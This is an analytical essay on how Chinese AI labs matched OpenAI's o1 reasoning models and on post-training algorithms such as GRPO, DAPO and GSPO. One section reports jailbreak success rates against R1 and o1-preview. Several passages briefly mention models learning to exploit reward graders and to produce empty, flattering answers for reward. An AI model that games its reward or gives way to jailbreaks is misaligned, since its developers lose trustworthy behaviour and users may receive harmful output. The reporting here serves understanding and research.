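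Outsiders disagreed about how much they had learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports computer scientist Sasha Rush's argument that a careful reader could work out quite a lot from it. The primer still compares four candidate explanations of how o1 worked, some much more complex than others.

Nathan Lambert initially thought that OpenAI had used process rewards, in which a model grades each step of a solution separately, and that o1 ran a small search over possible next steps while it answered. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he revisited that guess and set out the opposite case, that the model had learned to do all of the apparent search within its own chain of thought. OpenAI may have unintentionally encouraged the first explanation. Its post mentions that o1's AIME score rises to 93 percent if a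 "learned scoring function" picks the best of 1,000 answers, which could easily suggest that a grader was the main part of the method.

A forum comment, *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3*, goes further than Rush and calls reinforcement learning on chains of thought obvious, especially to anyone who had already thought of RLHF. The commenter said people had discussed it countless times in 2022 and 2023, and wondered why no competitor had done it at scale. That is a good question for anyone who believes the stack was inevitable, and DeepSeek's early failures are part of the answer.

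So rivals learned from the post which family of methods to try and that the effort would be worthwhile, but not which version worked, and experienced people guessed wrong.

### The first five months

Chinese teams started at once, and a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a progress report within four weeks. On 16 November Moonshot AI presented k0-math, a model for mathematical problems. According to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*, k0-math achieved 83 percent of the AIME score of o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, in Moonshot's own tests. Other Chinese teams measured o1-mini at 64 and 70 percent, so k0-math would have scored somewhere in the fifties. OpenAI reported 45 percent for o1-preview.

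| Developer | Model or project | Date | Months after o1-preview | Published a method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partners | O1 Replication Journey, part 1 | October 2024 | 1 | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | k0-math | November 2024 | 2 | No |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite (preview) | November 2024 | 2 | No |
| Alibaba | QwQ (preview) | November 2024 | 2 | No |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | 3 | No |
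| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | 4 | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | 4 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5 | No |

Google and Anthropic are the comparison group here, as Meta was for RLHF. Both had far more compute than DeepSeek or Moonshot but also lacked OpenAI's method. Their first public reasoning models came out three and five months after o1-preview, respectively, so there is no sign of an extra Chinese lag. Release dates are a crude measure, since Anthropic could have had a working model for months before releasing it, and the November previews were less capable than the models that followed in January.

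Some of the Chinese work may also have begun before o1. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told reporters at the k0-math launch that the company had worked on reinforcement learning "from early on". He gave no dates, and he had an incentive to claim an early start because a rival had succeeded two months before. He also expected compute not to be the bottleneck in post-training for a long time, which he thought would favour a company like his.

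### How R1-Zero learned to reason

DeepSeek released R1 with a paper in January 2025, and Nature published a peer-reviewed version that September. The most revealing part of the paper is about R1-Zero, an experimental model trained without supervised fine-tuning.

DeepSeek started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and used a short template to instruct it to reason before answering. At each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions with known answers. Automatic checks rewarded attempts for correct answers and for keeping to the format. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of reasoning and did not reward the quality of its reasoning. The GRPO algorithm then made the higher-scoring attempts at each question more likely. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or more than five million attempts.

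The answers grew longer as training went on, presumably because the model was right more often when it checked its work or tried a second approach. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, then quickly became more common after step 8,000. Some of the later growth in length came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum answer length at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

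R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. When the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts, the score reached 86.7 percent.

The method depends on a base model that already gets some answers right. If the model has a 15.6 percent chance of solving a question on each attempt, 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer 93 percent of the time. If it has a 1 percent chance, they will do so only 15 percent of the time. A batch with no correct answer gives the model almost nothing to learn from. Only R1-Zero's post-training went without example reasoning, since its base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code from the web.

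R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek took several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and another model tidy them up, and used them for a first round of fine-tuning before further training. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

The Nature version gives the cost as $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. R1-Zero accounts for $202,000 of this, the rest of R1's reinforcement learning for $82,000 and the fine-tuning data for $10,000. The R1-Zero run used 512 chips for a little over eight days. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news story, gives a further cost of about $6 million for the base model. Neither figure seems to include staff or failed experiments. Even so, post-training cost far less than the base model, as it had for InstructGPT.

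### Kimi k1.5 arrived at the same recipe

*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) described Moonshot's method in the same week that R1 was published. Like R1-Zero, Moonshot's system left out three complicated components. It used no tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a solution, and no process reward models. It also had no value function, a second network that predicts how well an unfinished answer will turn out.

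| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 |
| o1 (December 2024 version) | 79.2 | 96.4 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 95.9 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 77.5 | 96.2 |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the last four models are practically tied on it. Kimi k1.5 also scored 74.9 on MathVista, a test of math questions with pictures. On the programming site Codeforces, it reached the 94th percentile and R1 reached the 96th.

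Two Chinese companies published much the same simple recipe within days of each other, too soon for either to have copied it from the other's paper. But they had the same hints from OpenAI, and staff in the same industry talk to each other. Du and colleagues say that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models had not produced competitive results. If so, the two teams had little reason from the public literature to expect success, and probably learned from o1 that it could be done.

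### The dead ends

The Shanghai group's attempt shows that a capable team could get the method wrong. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) said they did not expect to match o1 and wanted to document the attempt, including their mistakes. They bet on reasoning trees and process rewards, with a program exploring many routes through a problem and a model grading the steps. They then joined routes into one long text, wrong turns included, and fine-tuned a model to imitate it.

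Training on 327 such examples raised the model's MATH-500 score by a little over 8 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning on direct solutions. Qin and colleagues believed they had worked out the most important part of o1. They were right that a model benefits from seeing mistakes and recoveries as well as finished solutions. But they were constructing by hand the kind of reasoning that R1-Zero would later develop through trial and error, and their 7-billion-parameter model started out so weak that it remained far behind o1 even after the gain.

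DeepSeek had tried the same ideas. It found process rewards hard to use because nobody could define a "step" in general reasoning, or reliably tell whether one was correct. A model trained on process rewards also learned to exploit the grader's errors. Tree search had helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, but a text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game. When DeepSeek limited the branching to keep the search manageable, the model tended to settle for poor solutions. DeepSeek adds that these failures do not prove the approaches can't work.

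These detours resulted partly from what Western labs had published. OpenAI released influential research on grading individual steps in 2023, along with the data, which Qin and colleagues used. A full paper on o1 would probably have saved both teams some weeks or months.

DeepSeek's first attempts at plain reinforcement learning failed as well. It began with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and made no real progress on AIME. The method worked only when DeepSeek moved to models with at least 32 billion parameters. This partly answers the forum commenter, since the base models of 2022 may have been too weak for the obvious idea to work, just as GPT-2 had been too weak for preference training.

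### The charge that R1 was a copy

In November 2024 the Shanghai group changed course and trained on o1's outputs. The second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports fine-tuning a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model on tens of thousands of solutions from o1. The model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. A difference of one problem could easily be chance, so it is safer to say that the model matched o1-preview. The method took very little ingenuity, though Huang and colleagues mention that it required careful prompting. OpenAI made the copying harder by hiding o1's raw reasoning, but evidently did not prevent it.

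They were uneasy about the result. They suspected many of that autumn's announcements rested on undisclosed distillation, and worried that a generation of researchers would learn to copy stronger models instead of inventing methods. When R1 appeared two months later, people had good reason to ask whether DeepSeek had also used distillation without disclosing it. Media reports in January 2025 said that OpenAI researchers thought it had.

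During Nature's peer review, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the base model had been trained on web pages containing many answers from those models, but said it had not included them deliberately. DeepSeek says the base model's training data ends in July 2024, two months before o1's release, so the answers should have come from older models that did not reason at length.

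DeepSeek also repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024 that was too old to have been trained on o1's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own tuned version. This supports the claim that reasoning behaviour can appear without training on a stronger model's output, but it doesn't prove that R1 reached its much higher score of 79.8 percent that way.

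Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the referees, told Nature that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's outputs. But the results of other labs' attempts to reproduce the work suggested to him that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without them. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in a publication.

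The evidence favours DeepSeek on the main point, but its denial is narrower than the accusation. The denial covers reasoning examples and does not address what was in the ordinary chat data that R1 inherited from DeepSeek-V3. The dispute matters a great deal for the question of who could have invented the method, but less for counterfactual A. Rivals can query a public product, so any help they get from its outputs belongs in the estimate of how quickly they would manage without the paper.

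### Refusals did not keep pace with reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI also announced a result that might interest a censor more than AIME scores. It had taught o1-preview to reason about its safety rules, the approach it later described as deliberative alignment. On a difficult set of harmful requests, including jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules), the share of safe responses rose from 71.4 percent for GPT-4o to 93.4 percent for o1-preview. o1-preview was also slightly better than GPT-4o at answering harmless requests that looked suspicious.

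DeepSeek did not match this in January. In its own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25 percent of the prompts, and to 86 percent once the researchers reworded them as jailbreaks. With DeepSeek's separate risk control system switched on, the figures fell to 8.5 and 4.3 percent, mostly because the system rejected the jailbreaks. The two companies used different tests, so the numbers can't be compared directly. The prompts covered harm in general, and R1 may well be stricter about Chinese politics.

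DeepSeek may have cared less about jailbreaks than about mathematics. Refusals are also harder to learn by trial and error, because there is no answer key to check them against. So how quickly Chinese developers matched o1's reasoning may be a poor guide to how soon they would match an alignment method that its inventors kept secret.

### The Olympiad proofs

A second case followed in July 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an internal model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language. Neither company explained the method behind its model.

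DeepSeek could not simply extend R1's training method to proofs, because a proof has no final answer for a program to check. It had left proofs out of R1's training for that reason. The alternative was to have a model grade the proofs, but DeepSeek had avoided model graders in mathematics because the models being trained learn to exploit them.

Four months later, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) described a way round the problem. The team first trained a verifier to read a proof, list its flaws and score it 1, 0.5 or 0, with more reward the closer its score came to an expert's. But the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so the team trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real. The average quality of the verifier's critiques, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

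The researchers then trained a model to write proofs and mark its own work. Provided it kept to the format, its reward was

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its own critique)

A worthless proof earns nothing if the model rates it perfect, but 0.24 if the model describes its flaws accurately. A correct proof that the model rates as correct earns the full 1. The model therefore gets a higher reward for finding its mistakes, and a still higher one for fixing them before it finishes. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the models replaced human marking.

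DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It needed a lot of computing, starting with 64 proofs for each problem, checking each proof 64 times and refining the best for up to 16 rounds. It attempted the Olympiad problems after they were public.

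Shao and colleagues call DeepMind's medal an "existence proof" that language models can check complex proofs. They plainly acknowledge the value of a demonstration, although they also cite earlier public research that pointed the same way. DeepSeek matched DeepMind's result, but nobody outside DeepMind knew whether it had used the same method.

Seed-Prover, which the Chinese company ByteDance described in a July 2025 paper, also solved five of the six problems, using formal proofs that a computer can check. ByteDance must have done most of that work before the gold medals were announced. But DeepMind had shown in 2024 that formal proofs could earn a silver medal, so this was another case of extending an approach that someone else had already demonstrated.

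### What withholding the paper cost

R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview. Even if OpenAI had published its whole recipe with o1-preview, DeepSeek could not have matched o1 before that day, so withholding the recipe delayed DeepSeek by at most a little over four months. The delay was probably shorter, because DeepSeek would still have had to collect questions, build the training software and run it. It also did not release DeepSeek-V3, whose base model R1 needed, until December 2024. The same reasoning limits the delay for the Olympiad proofs to about four months.

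DeepSeek and Moonshot then published what they had found, which ended the secrecy for everyone. Sun thought almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning for language models might owe something to R1.

The fastest of several well-equipped teams took four months, working on a problem with an obvious commercial reward and results that were easy to check. OpenAI had also said that reinforcement learning was the key. If it had released o1 without explaining anything about how it worked, more teams might have tried reasoning trees, as the Shanghai group did, and the wait could have been longer.

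OpenAI had kept quiet about o1 for some time before releasing it. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* traces the first leaks about the project to November 2023, ten months before the release. In that time rivals had rumours but no product, which is closer to counterfactual B. No Chinese developer released anything comparable during those months, and neither did Google or Anthropic. This may mean that rumours do little to spur rivals, or only that most base models were not yet good enough.

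None of this bears on counterfactual C, in which no Western lab makes the discovery, because every team in the table knew that o1 existed and roughly what it could do before it released anything. DeepSeek persisted through failures with small models, process rewards and tree search, but we can't tell from the outcome whether it would have done so without knowing that somebody had succeeded. The Qwen2-Math experiment might have helped, but DeepSeek's wording leaves it unclear whether the training took place before o1's release or only the base model dates from then. At least some of the testing came later, since it used the 2025 AIME. Training logs from before 12 September 2024 that showed answers growing longer under a plain right-or-wrong reward would be far better evidence about C than anything DeepSeek has published on R1.

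## Methods that Chinese labs originated or reinvented

With o1, Chinese teams were trying to match a result that OpenAI had already shown to be possible. But they have also published post-training methods that no Western lab had demonstrated first, and American and European developers now use several of them. Whether each method counts as an invention depends on what it added, what it built on and whether a Western group developed something equivalent at about the same time.

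Nearly all of these methods began as responses to problems with PPO. RLHF with PPO normally keeps four large models in memory: the language model being trained, a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a value network that predicts how well an answer will score. PPO also has many settings that are hard to tune. By the spring of 2023, many groups wanted to train on preferences, but few had OpenAI's hardware or experience with reinforcement learning.

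### Preference training without reinforcement learning

An early way round PPO came from Alibaba and Tsinghua that April. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, proposed collecting several answers to each prompt before training starts, from the model itself, from other models or from people. A reward model or a human labeller ranks them. The language model then scores each answer by p, the average log probability it gives to the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), and training reduces

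loss = Σ max(0, p_worse − p_better) − log π(best answer | x)

The sum covers every pair of answers to the prompt. A pair adds to the loss only if the model assigns the worse answer a higher likelihood than the better one. The last term is the ordinary SFT loss on the top-ranked answer.

If a labeller prefers the polite refusal to the VPN question, and p is −0.8 for the frank answer and −1.1 for the refusal, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss. Once training has made the refusal more likely than the frank answer, the pair adds nothing and only the SFT term still affects training.

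Stanford's DPO, which followed at the end of May, also trains directly on ranked answers, but with a different loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(better|x) / π₀(better|x) ] − β log[ π(worse|x) / π₀(worse|x) ] )

RRHF compares the probabilities of the two answers with each other. DPO compares how far each answer's probability has moved from its value under the starting model, π₀. Neither has moved when training begins, so every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, even where the model already prefers the right answer. If training then makes the refusal ten times as likely and the frank answer half as likely, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to 0.55. The loss never reaches zero, but its gradient shrinks as the difference between the two changes grows. The DPO paper also derives its loss from the RLHF objective, whereas RRHF's loss is a rule of thumb that worked.

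The comparison with π₀ partly replaces the KL penalty. RRHF usually doesn't need the penalty because developers collect the answers before training. When Yuan and colleagues let the model write new answers as it trained, its average reward rose from about −1 to 0.34, but it produced what they called "very friendly but meaningless responses", mostly thanks and offers of further help. Adding a KL penalty largely fixed this but required keeping another model in memory.

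In its normal form, RRHF needs one or two models, compared with four for PPO, and adds about 30 lines of code to SFT. Human judges preferred RRHF's answers 27 percent of the time and PPO's 25 percent, and rated the rest as ties.

In the same month, *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), from a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, introduced an even simpler method. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the winners and starts again. Dong and colleagues describe RRHF as independent work from the same time, and Yuan and colleagues call RAFT contemporary. When Yuan and colleagues removed the ranking term from RRHF, leaving only imitation of the best answer, the average reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14.

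Google's version, *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), came out in May. Its loss is almost the same as RRHF's, except that the better answer has to beat the worse one by a set margin, and it compares answers by total log probability instead of the average per token. The team trained on the comparisons OpenAI had released with its summarization work. Judges preferred the summaries from Google's 770-million-parameter model to those from OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter RLHF model by 66 percent to 34, although training the smaller model also used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model.

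The two losses are similar because both teams adapted 2022 methods for generating text, replacing similarity to a reference text with human preferences. Yuan and colleagues took their loss from BRIO, a summarisation method from Yale and Carnegie Mellon, and dropped its margin. Zhao and colleagues adapted a method from Google itself.

With RRHF, a Chinese team was about a month ahead of Google and Stanford in training on ranked answers without reinforcement learning. Of these four groups, only Stanford found the exact link to the RLHF objective, with DPO, so who came first depends on which of the two counts as the invention. DPO also caught on in China, where DeepSeek had used it by January 2024 even though RRHF was older and Chinese.

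### Dropping the value network

Another way to make RLHF cheaper is to keep the reinforcement learning and remove the value network. The idea goes back to REINFORCE, an algorithm that the American computer scientist Ronald Williams published in its best-known form in 1992. For each answer y with reward R, it changes the model in proportion to

(R − b) ∇ log π(y|x)

Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes y more likely, and b is a baseline. An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's own answers. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer therefore changes how noisy the updates are but not their average.

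A sensible baseline b is the reward the model usually gets on that question. The answer's advantage, R − b, is how much better it did than usual. PPO trains the value network to predict this baseline.

In October 2023, a team led from Shenzhen published a method that trains the model without a value network. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has the model write one extra answer, always choosing the most likely next token, and uses that answer's reward as the baseline. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the value network and everything needed to train it had taken up 46 percent of the GPU memory. Training without it ran about 1.6 times as fast.

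It also fitted on A800s, the chip Nvidia made for China, without the slow workaround of moving some data out of GPU memory. Limited hardware gave Chinese groups a good reason to look for this memory saving, but it can't be the only reason anyone did, because Cohere, a Canadian company outside the export restrictions, was soon looking for it too.

GRPO first appeared in February 2024, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), eleven months before R1 made it famous. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and their average reward serves as the baseline. DeepSeek also divides by the group's standard deviation, which puts questions with widely spread rewards and questions with similar ones on the same scale:

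A = (r − mean of group) / (standard deviation of group)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and three are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one has −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a correct answer changes the model more when correct answers are rare.

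GRPO kept most of PPO but removed the value network, which is usually about as large as the language model and takes up memory and computation during training. The value network is also hard to train well, because it must make a prediction at every token although the reward usually arrives only at the end. Without it, the model has to write many answers to each question, 64 in DeepSeek's experiment. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. The rewards came from a trained reward model, whereas the later R1-Zero used plain answer checks.

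Cohere's paper, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), came out the same month. It argued that PPO's safeguards suit agents that start out knowing nothing, and that a pretrained language model needs less protection from bad updates because it already writes sensible text. It used a method that Wouter Kool and others in Amsterdam published in 2019, in which the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers. In the example, a correct answer would get 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 and a wrong one 0 − 3/7 = −0.43.

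Both figures are exactly 8/7 of the difference between the reward and the group mean. For any group of k answers, the factor is k/(k − 1). So before DeepSeek divides by the standard deviation, the two companies' advantages differ only by a constant factor, which a developer could offset by adjusting the learning rate.

In Cohere's tests, this method beat PPO, DPO and RAFT on every dataset and model. Julia Kreutzer, who had led the 2018 studies of ratings from eBay shoppers and Heidelberg students, co-wrote the paper. The paper credits concurrent work from 2023, evidently ReMax, with also using extra answers to reduce noise.

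ReMax came out four months before Cohere's work, and GRPO came out at about the same time as Cohere's. But the idea of using several answers as baselines for each other was by then nearly five years old.

### Repairs to GRPO

R1 made GRPO popular, but groups that tried to replicate DeepSeek's results soon ran into trouble, much of it caused by the clipping that GRPO inherited from PPO. Developers update the model several times on each batch of answers to get more out of it. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers, so the algorithm divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it. Once this ratio moves too far from 1, typically below 0.8 or above 1.2, clipping stops the token from pushing the model further in the same direction.

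When researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba base model with plain GRPO, it scored only 30 percent on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek had reached 47 percent with the same base model. In *DAPO* (2025), the researchers suggest that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details, and they describe their own fixes.

One fault was that the model's answers to a question became nearly identical early in training, which left it little to learn from. Clipping restricts unlikely tokens far more than likely ones. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28. It also skips questions where the model's answers are all right or all wrong, because every advantage in such a group is zero. Finally, it gives each token the same weight in long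 and short answers and softens the penalty for answers that run past the length limit.

Together, the changes raised the score from 30 to 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. Skipping the uninformative questions brought the largest single gain, 8 points, though the size of each gain depends partly on the order in which the team added the changes.

The episode was a small test, within China, of what happens when a lab withholds part of a method. DeepSeek had published its algorithm but apparently left out some of what was needed to make it work well. Within eight weeks of R1's release, another Chinese team had beaten DeepSeek's score on the same base model and released its own code and data.

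MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, also had trouble with clipping. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that GRPO failed to bring out long reasoning in the company's model. The tokens that clipping removed often marked a change of direction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Recheck". The model seldom used these tokens at first, so a single update could move their ratios past the limit. MiniMax updated its model 16 times on each batch, and these tokens contributed nothing after the first update.

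MiniMax found DAPO's higher limit on the probability ratio less effective with many updates per batch. Its alternative, CISPO, caps the ratio but keeps the token in the update. In a test on the same Alibaba base model, CISPO matched DAPO's score in half the training steps.

Alibaba's Qwen team had a worse problem, because its training runs could collapse and fail again even when restarted from an earlier saved copy. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed these failures to the ratios. Each ratio is based on a single sampled token, which makes it very noisy, and the noise builds up over a long answer. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In one such model with 30 billion parameters, about 10 percent of the sub-networks used for the same answer were different after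 each update.

GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If four tokens have ratios of 2, 0.5, 1.1 and 0.95, two of them are outside GRPO's range, but GSPO's single ratio is 1.01. Averages over long answers vary much less than single-token ratios, so GSPO needs a far narrower range, which the team set at less than a thousandth either side of 1. Zheng and colleagues show higher scores than GRPO for the same compute, but they plot the results as curves and don't give a single figure for the gain. GSPO also let them drop a workaround that GRPO had needed on these models.

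There were Western precedents here too. Ahmadian and colleagues had argued seventeen months earlier that training should treat the whole answer as one unit because the reward is for the whole answer. Alibaba's reasoning is very close to theirs. In March 2025, the Montreal researcher Nicolas Le Roux and colleagues published a related way of limiting the ratios, which Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), likens to CISPO and GSPO.

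Chinese teams learned that clipping becomes a serious obstacle only with long reasoning and many updates per batch. They were among the first to train that way and publish the details. Cohere's experiments could hardly have shown this, because they used ordinary preference data and the model changed little between updates. In those experiments, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping came into play less than 5 percent of the time and that removing it did no harm.

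Researchers are still making repairs of this kind. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reproduces GSPO's results but finds that treating every token alike limits efficiency, so its method, ESPO, groups tokens by the model's uncertainty about them. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (February 2026) calls GRPO "a practical default" and tries to preserve more exploration than GRPO and GSPO. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026) changes fewer than 30 lines of DAPO's code to give more weight to rare correct answers on hard questions. All three keep GRPO's comparison within a group of answers.

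### Western labs adopt the Chinese versions

Western developers took up GRPO soon after R1. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a Meta project from February 2025 that used GRPO to train a model to repair software. The model solved 41 percent of the problems in a human-checked version of SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports. The Allen Institute for AI, which had used PPO for Tülu 3, switched to GRPO in early 2025. Nvidia used GRPO for the largest of its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models. The French company Mistral used it for Magistral and raised the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does.

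The refinements have also spread. In October 2025, a study led by Meta researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to examine how reinforcement learning scales. It compared several of these algorithms and recommended a recipe that includes CISPO and MiniMax's fix for a rounding problem in the model's output layer. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains with DAPO's version of GRPO, and *Thomson* (2026) uses GSPO.

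GRPO had been public for a year when Meta published SWE-RL, but R1 had been out for only about a month. American labs seem to have neglected a useful paper until a product drew attention to it, much as Chinese labs did with RLHF. Some may have used GRPO earlier without publishing, and they had less need of it while PPO was working for them. OpenAI and Anthropic seldom describe their algorithms, so it is hard to know how much they use any of these methods.

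### Improving a line of work and opening one

None of this shows that Chinese labs would have started the line of work themselves. GRPO is PPO without the value network, ReMax is REINFORCE with a particular baseline, and RRHF was designed to replace one stage of InstructGPT. If nobody had built RLHF with PPO, there would have been no resource-intensive value network to remove. The dependence also extended to models and data. Yuan and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA and Stanford's Alpaca on preference data from Anthropic, and the Hong Kong team used LLaMA with the same data.

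Removing parts from a working system is also easier than deciding what to build. A team can remove one model, retrain and check whether the score holds, and a typical RRHF run took four to six hours on eight GPUs. OpenAI's researchers had no working system to simplify in 2019. A sceptic can therefore accept every achievement described here and still see them all as the kind of work fast followers do well.

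I think this objection is right about what the methods can prove, but it applies equally to Stanford, Google and Cohere. DPO, SLiC-HF and Cohere's method also improved on work that others had started. The evidence gives no reason to think Chinese groups are worse at this work than comparable Western ones. However, REINFORCE, PPO and InstructGPT all came from the West.

The timing of the papers is more informative about the cost of withholding one.

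| Step | China or Hong Kong | West | Common starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training without reinforcement learning | RRHF and RAFT, April 2023 | SLiC-HF and DPO, May 2023 | InstructGPT; ranking losses from 2022 |
| Reinforcement learning without a value network | ReMax, October 2023; GRPO, February 2024 | Cohere's method, February 2024 | REINFORCE; PPO |
| Better handling of the ratios | DAPO, March 2025; CISPO, June 2025; GSPO, July 2025 | Le Roux and others, March 2025 | PPO's clipping |

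When many groups work on the same problem, several tend to find a next step within weeks or months of each other. If Stanford had kept DPO private, developers would still have had RRHF, RAFT and SLiC-HF. Without GRPO from DeepSeek, they would still have had Cohere's nearly identical advantage calculation that same month. Withholding any one of these papers would probably have delayed other developers by a few weeks or left them with a slightly less convenient method.

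These cases may make the argument look stronger than it is, as lists of multiple discoveries do. Only one group may have found DPO's exact solution, and a developer who would accept no alternative might have waited longer for it. The groups also drew on the same literature, so the cases don't show what would have happened if all of it had been withheld.

Opening a field is harder to separate from taking the next step than the objection suggests, since even the 2017 paper on human preferences had close predecessors. OpenAI stood out because it kept working on human feedback for years before anyone had shown the approach was valuable. To open a field in the same way, a Chinese lab would have to pursue an approach before any Western lab had demonstrated its value, get an important result, and then see Western labs follow. A new algorithm for a known task would not be enough, even if it were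 widely used.

DeepSeekMath-V2's method for training a model to criticise its own proofs comes fairly close to being an original Chinese method, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The original DeepSeekMath is a more interesting candidate, because DeepSeek was using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, with the same algorithm it later used to train R1. But other researchers had already applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, and DeepSeek's gain of five points on MATH gave little sign of the larger gains that followed. The model had only 7 billion parameters, a size at which DeepSeek's later attempts at R1-style training failed. Its answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for the long reasoning that made o1 and R1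 so much better.

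## How know-how travels through code, people and model outputs

The teams that simplified PPO used other groups' open models and data as well as their papers. If a lab withholds a paper, its rivals may therefore have several other ways to learn the method. Papers also tend to omit some of what readers need to make a method work, so having the paper may save less time than expected.

### Lasers and bombs

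Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can, according to the definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) showed its importance by tracing how a new kind of gas laser spread between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran the laser in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. The equipment was fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days. By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all of them and found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone from one.

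In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), the sociologist Collins gives one reason why a circuit diagram was not enough to build a working laser. People who followed the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up, close to the electrode, so they built one too.

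The scientists who had a working laser often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow the equations found the machining impossibly difficult. Yet lasers worked at another British laboratory, which had filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and at an American one, which had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Some scientists also withheld information on purpose, and one of the Canadians told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

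Know-how that is hard to learn from an article isn't always hard to develop, though. In a footnote, Collins mentions a British and a French laboratory that were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version of the laser, but neither had thought of the simpler version.

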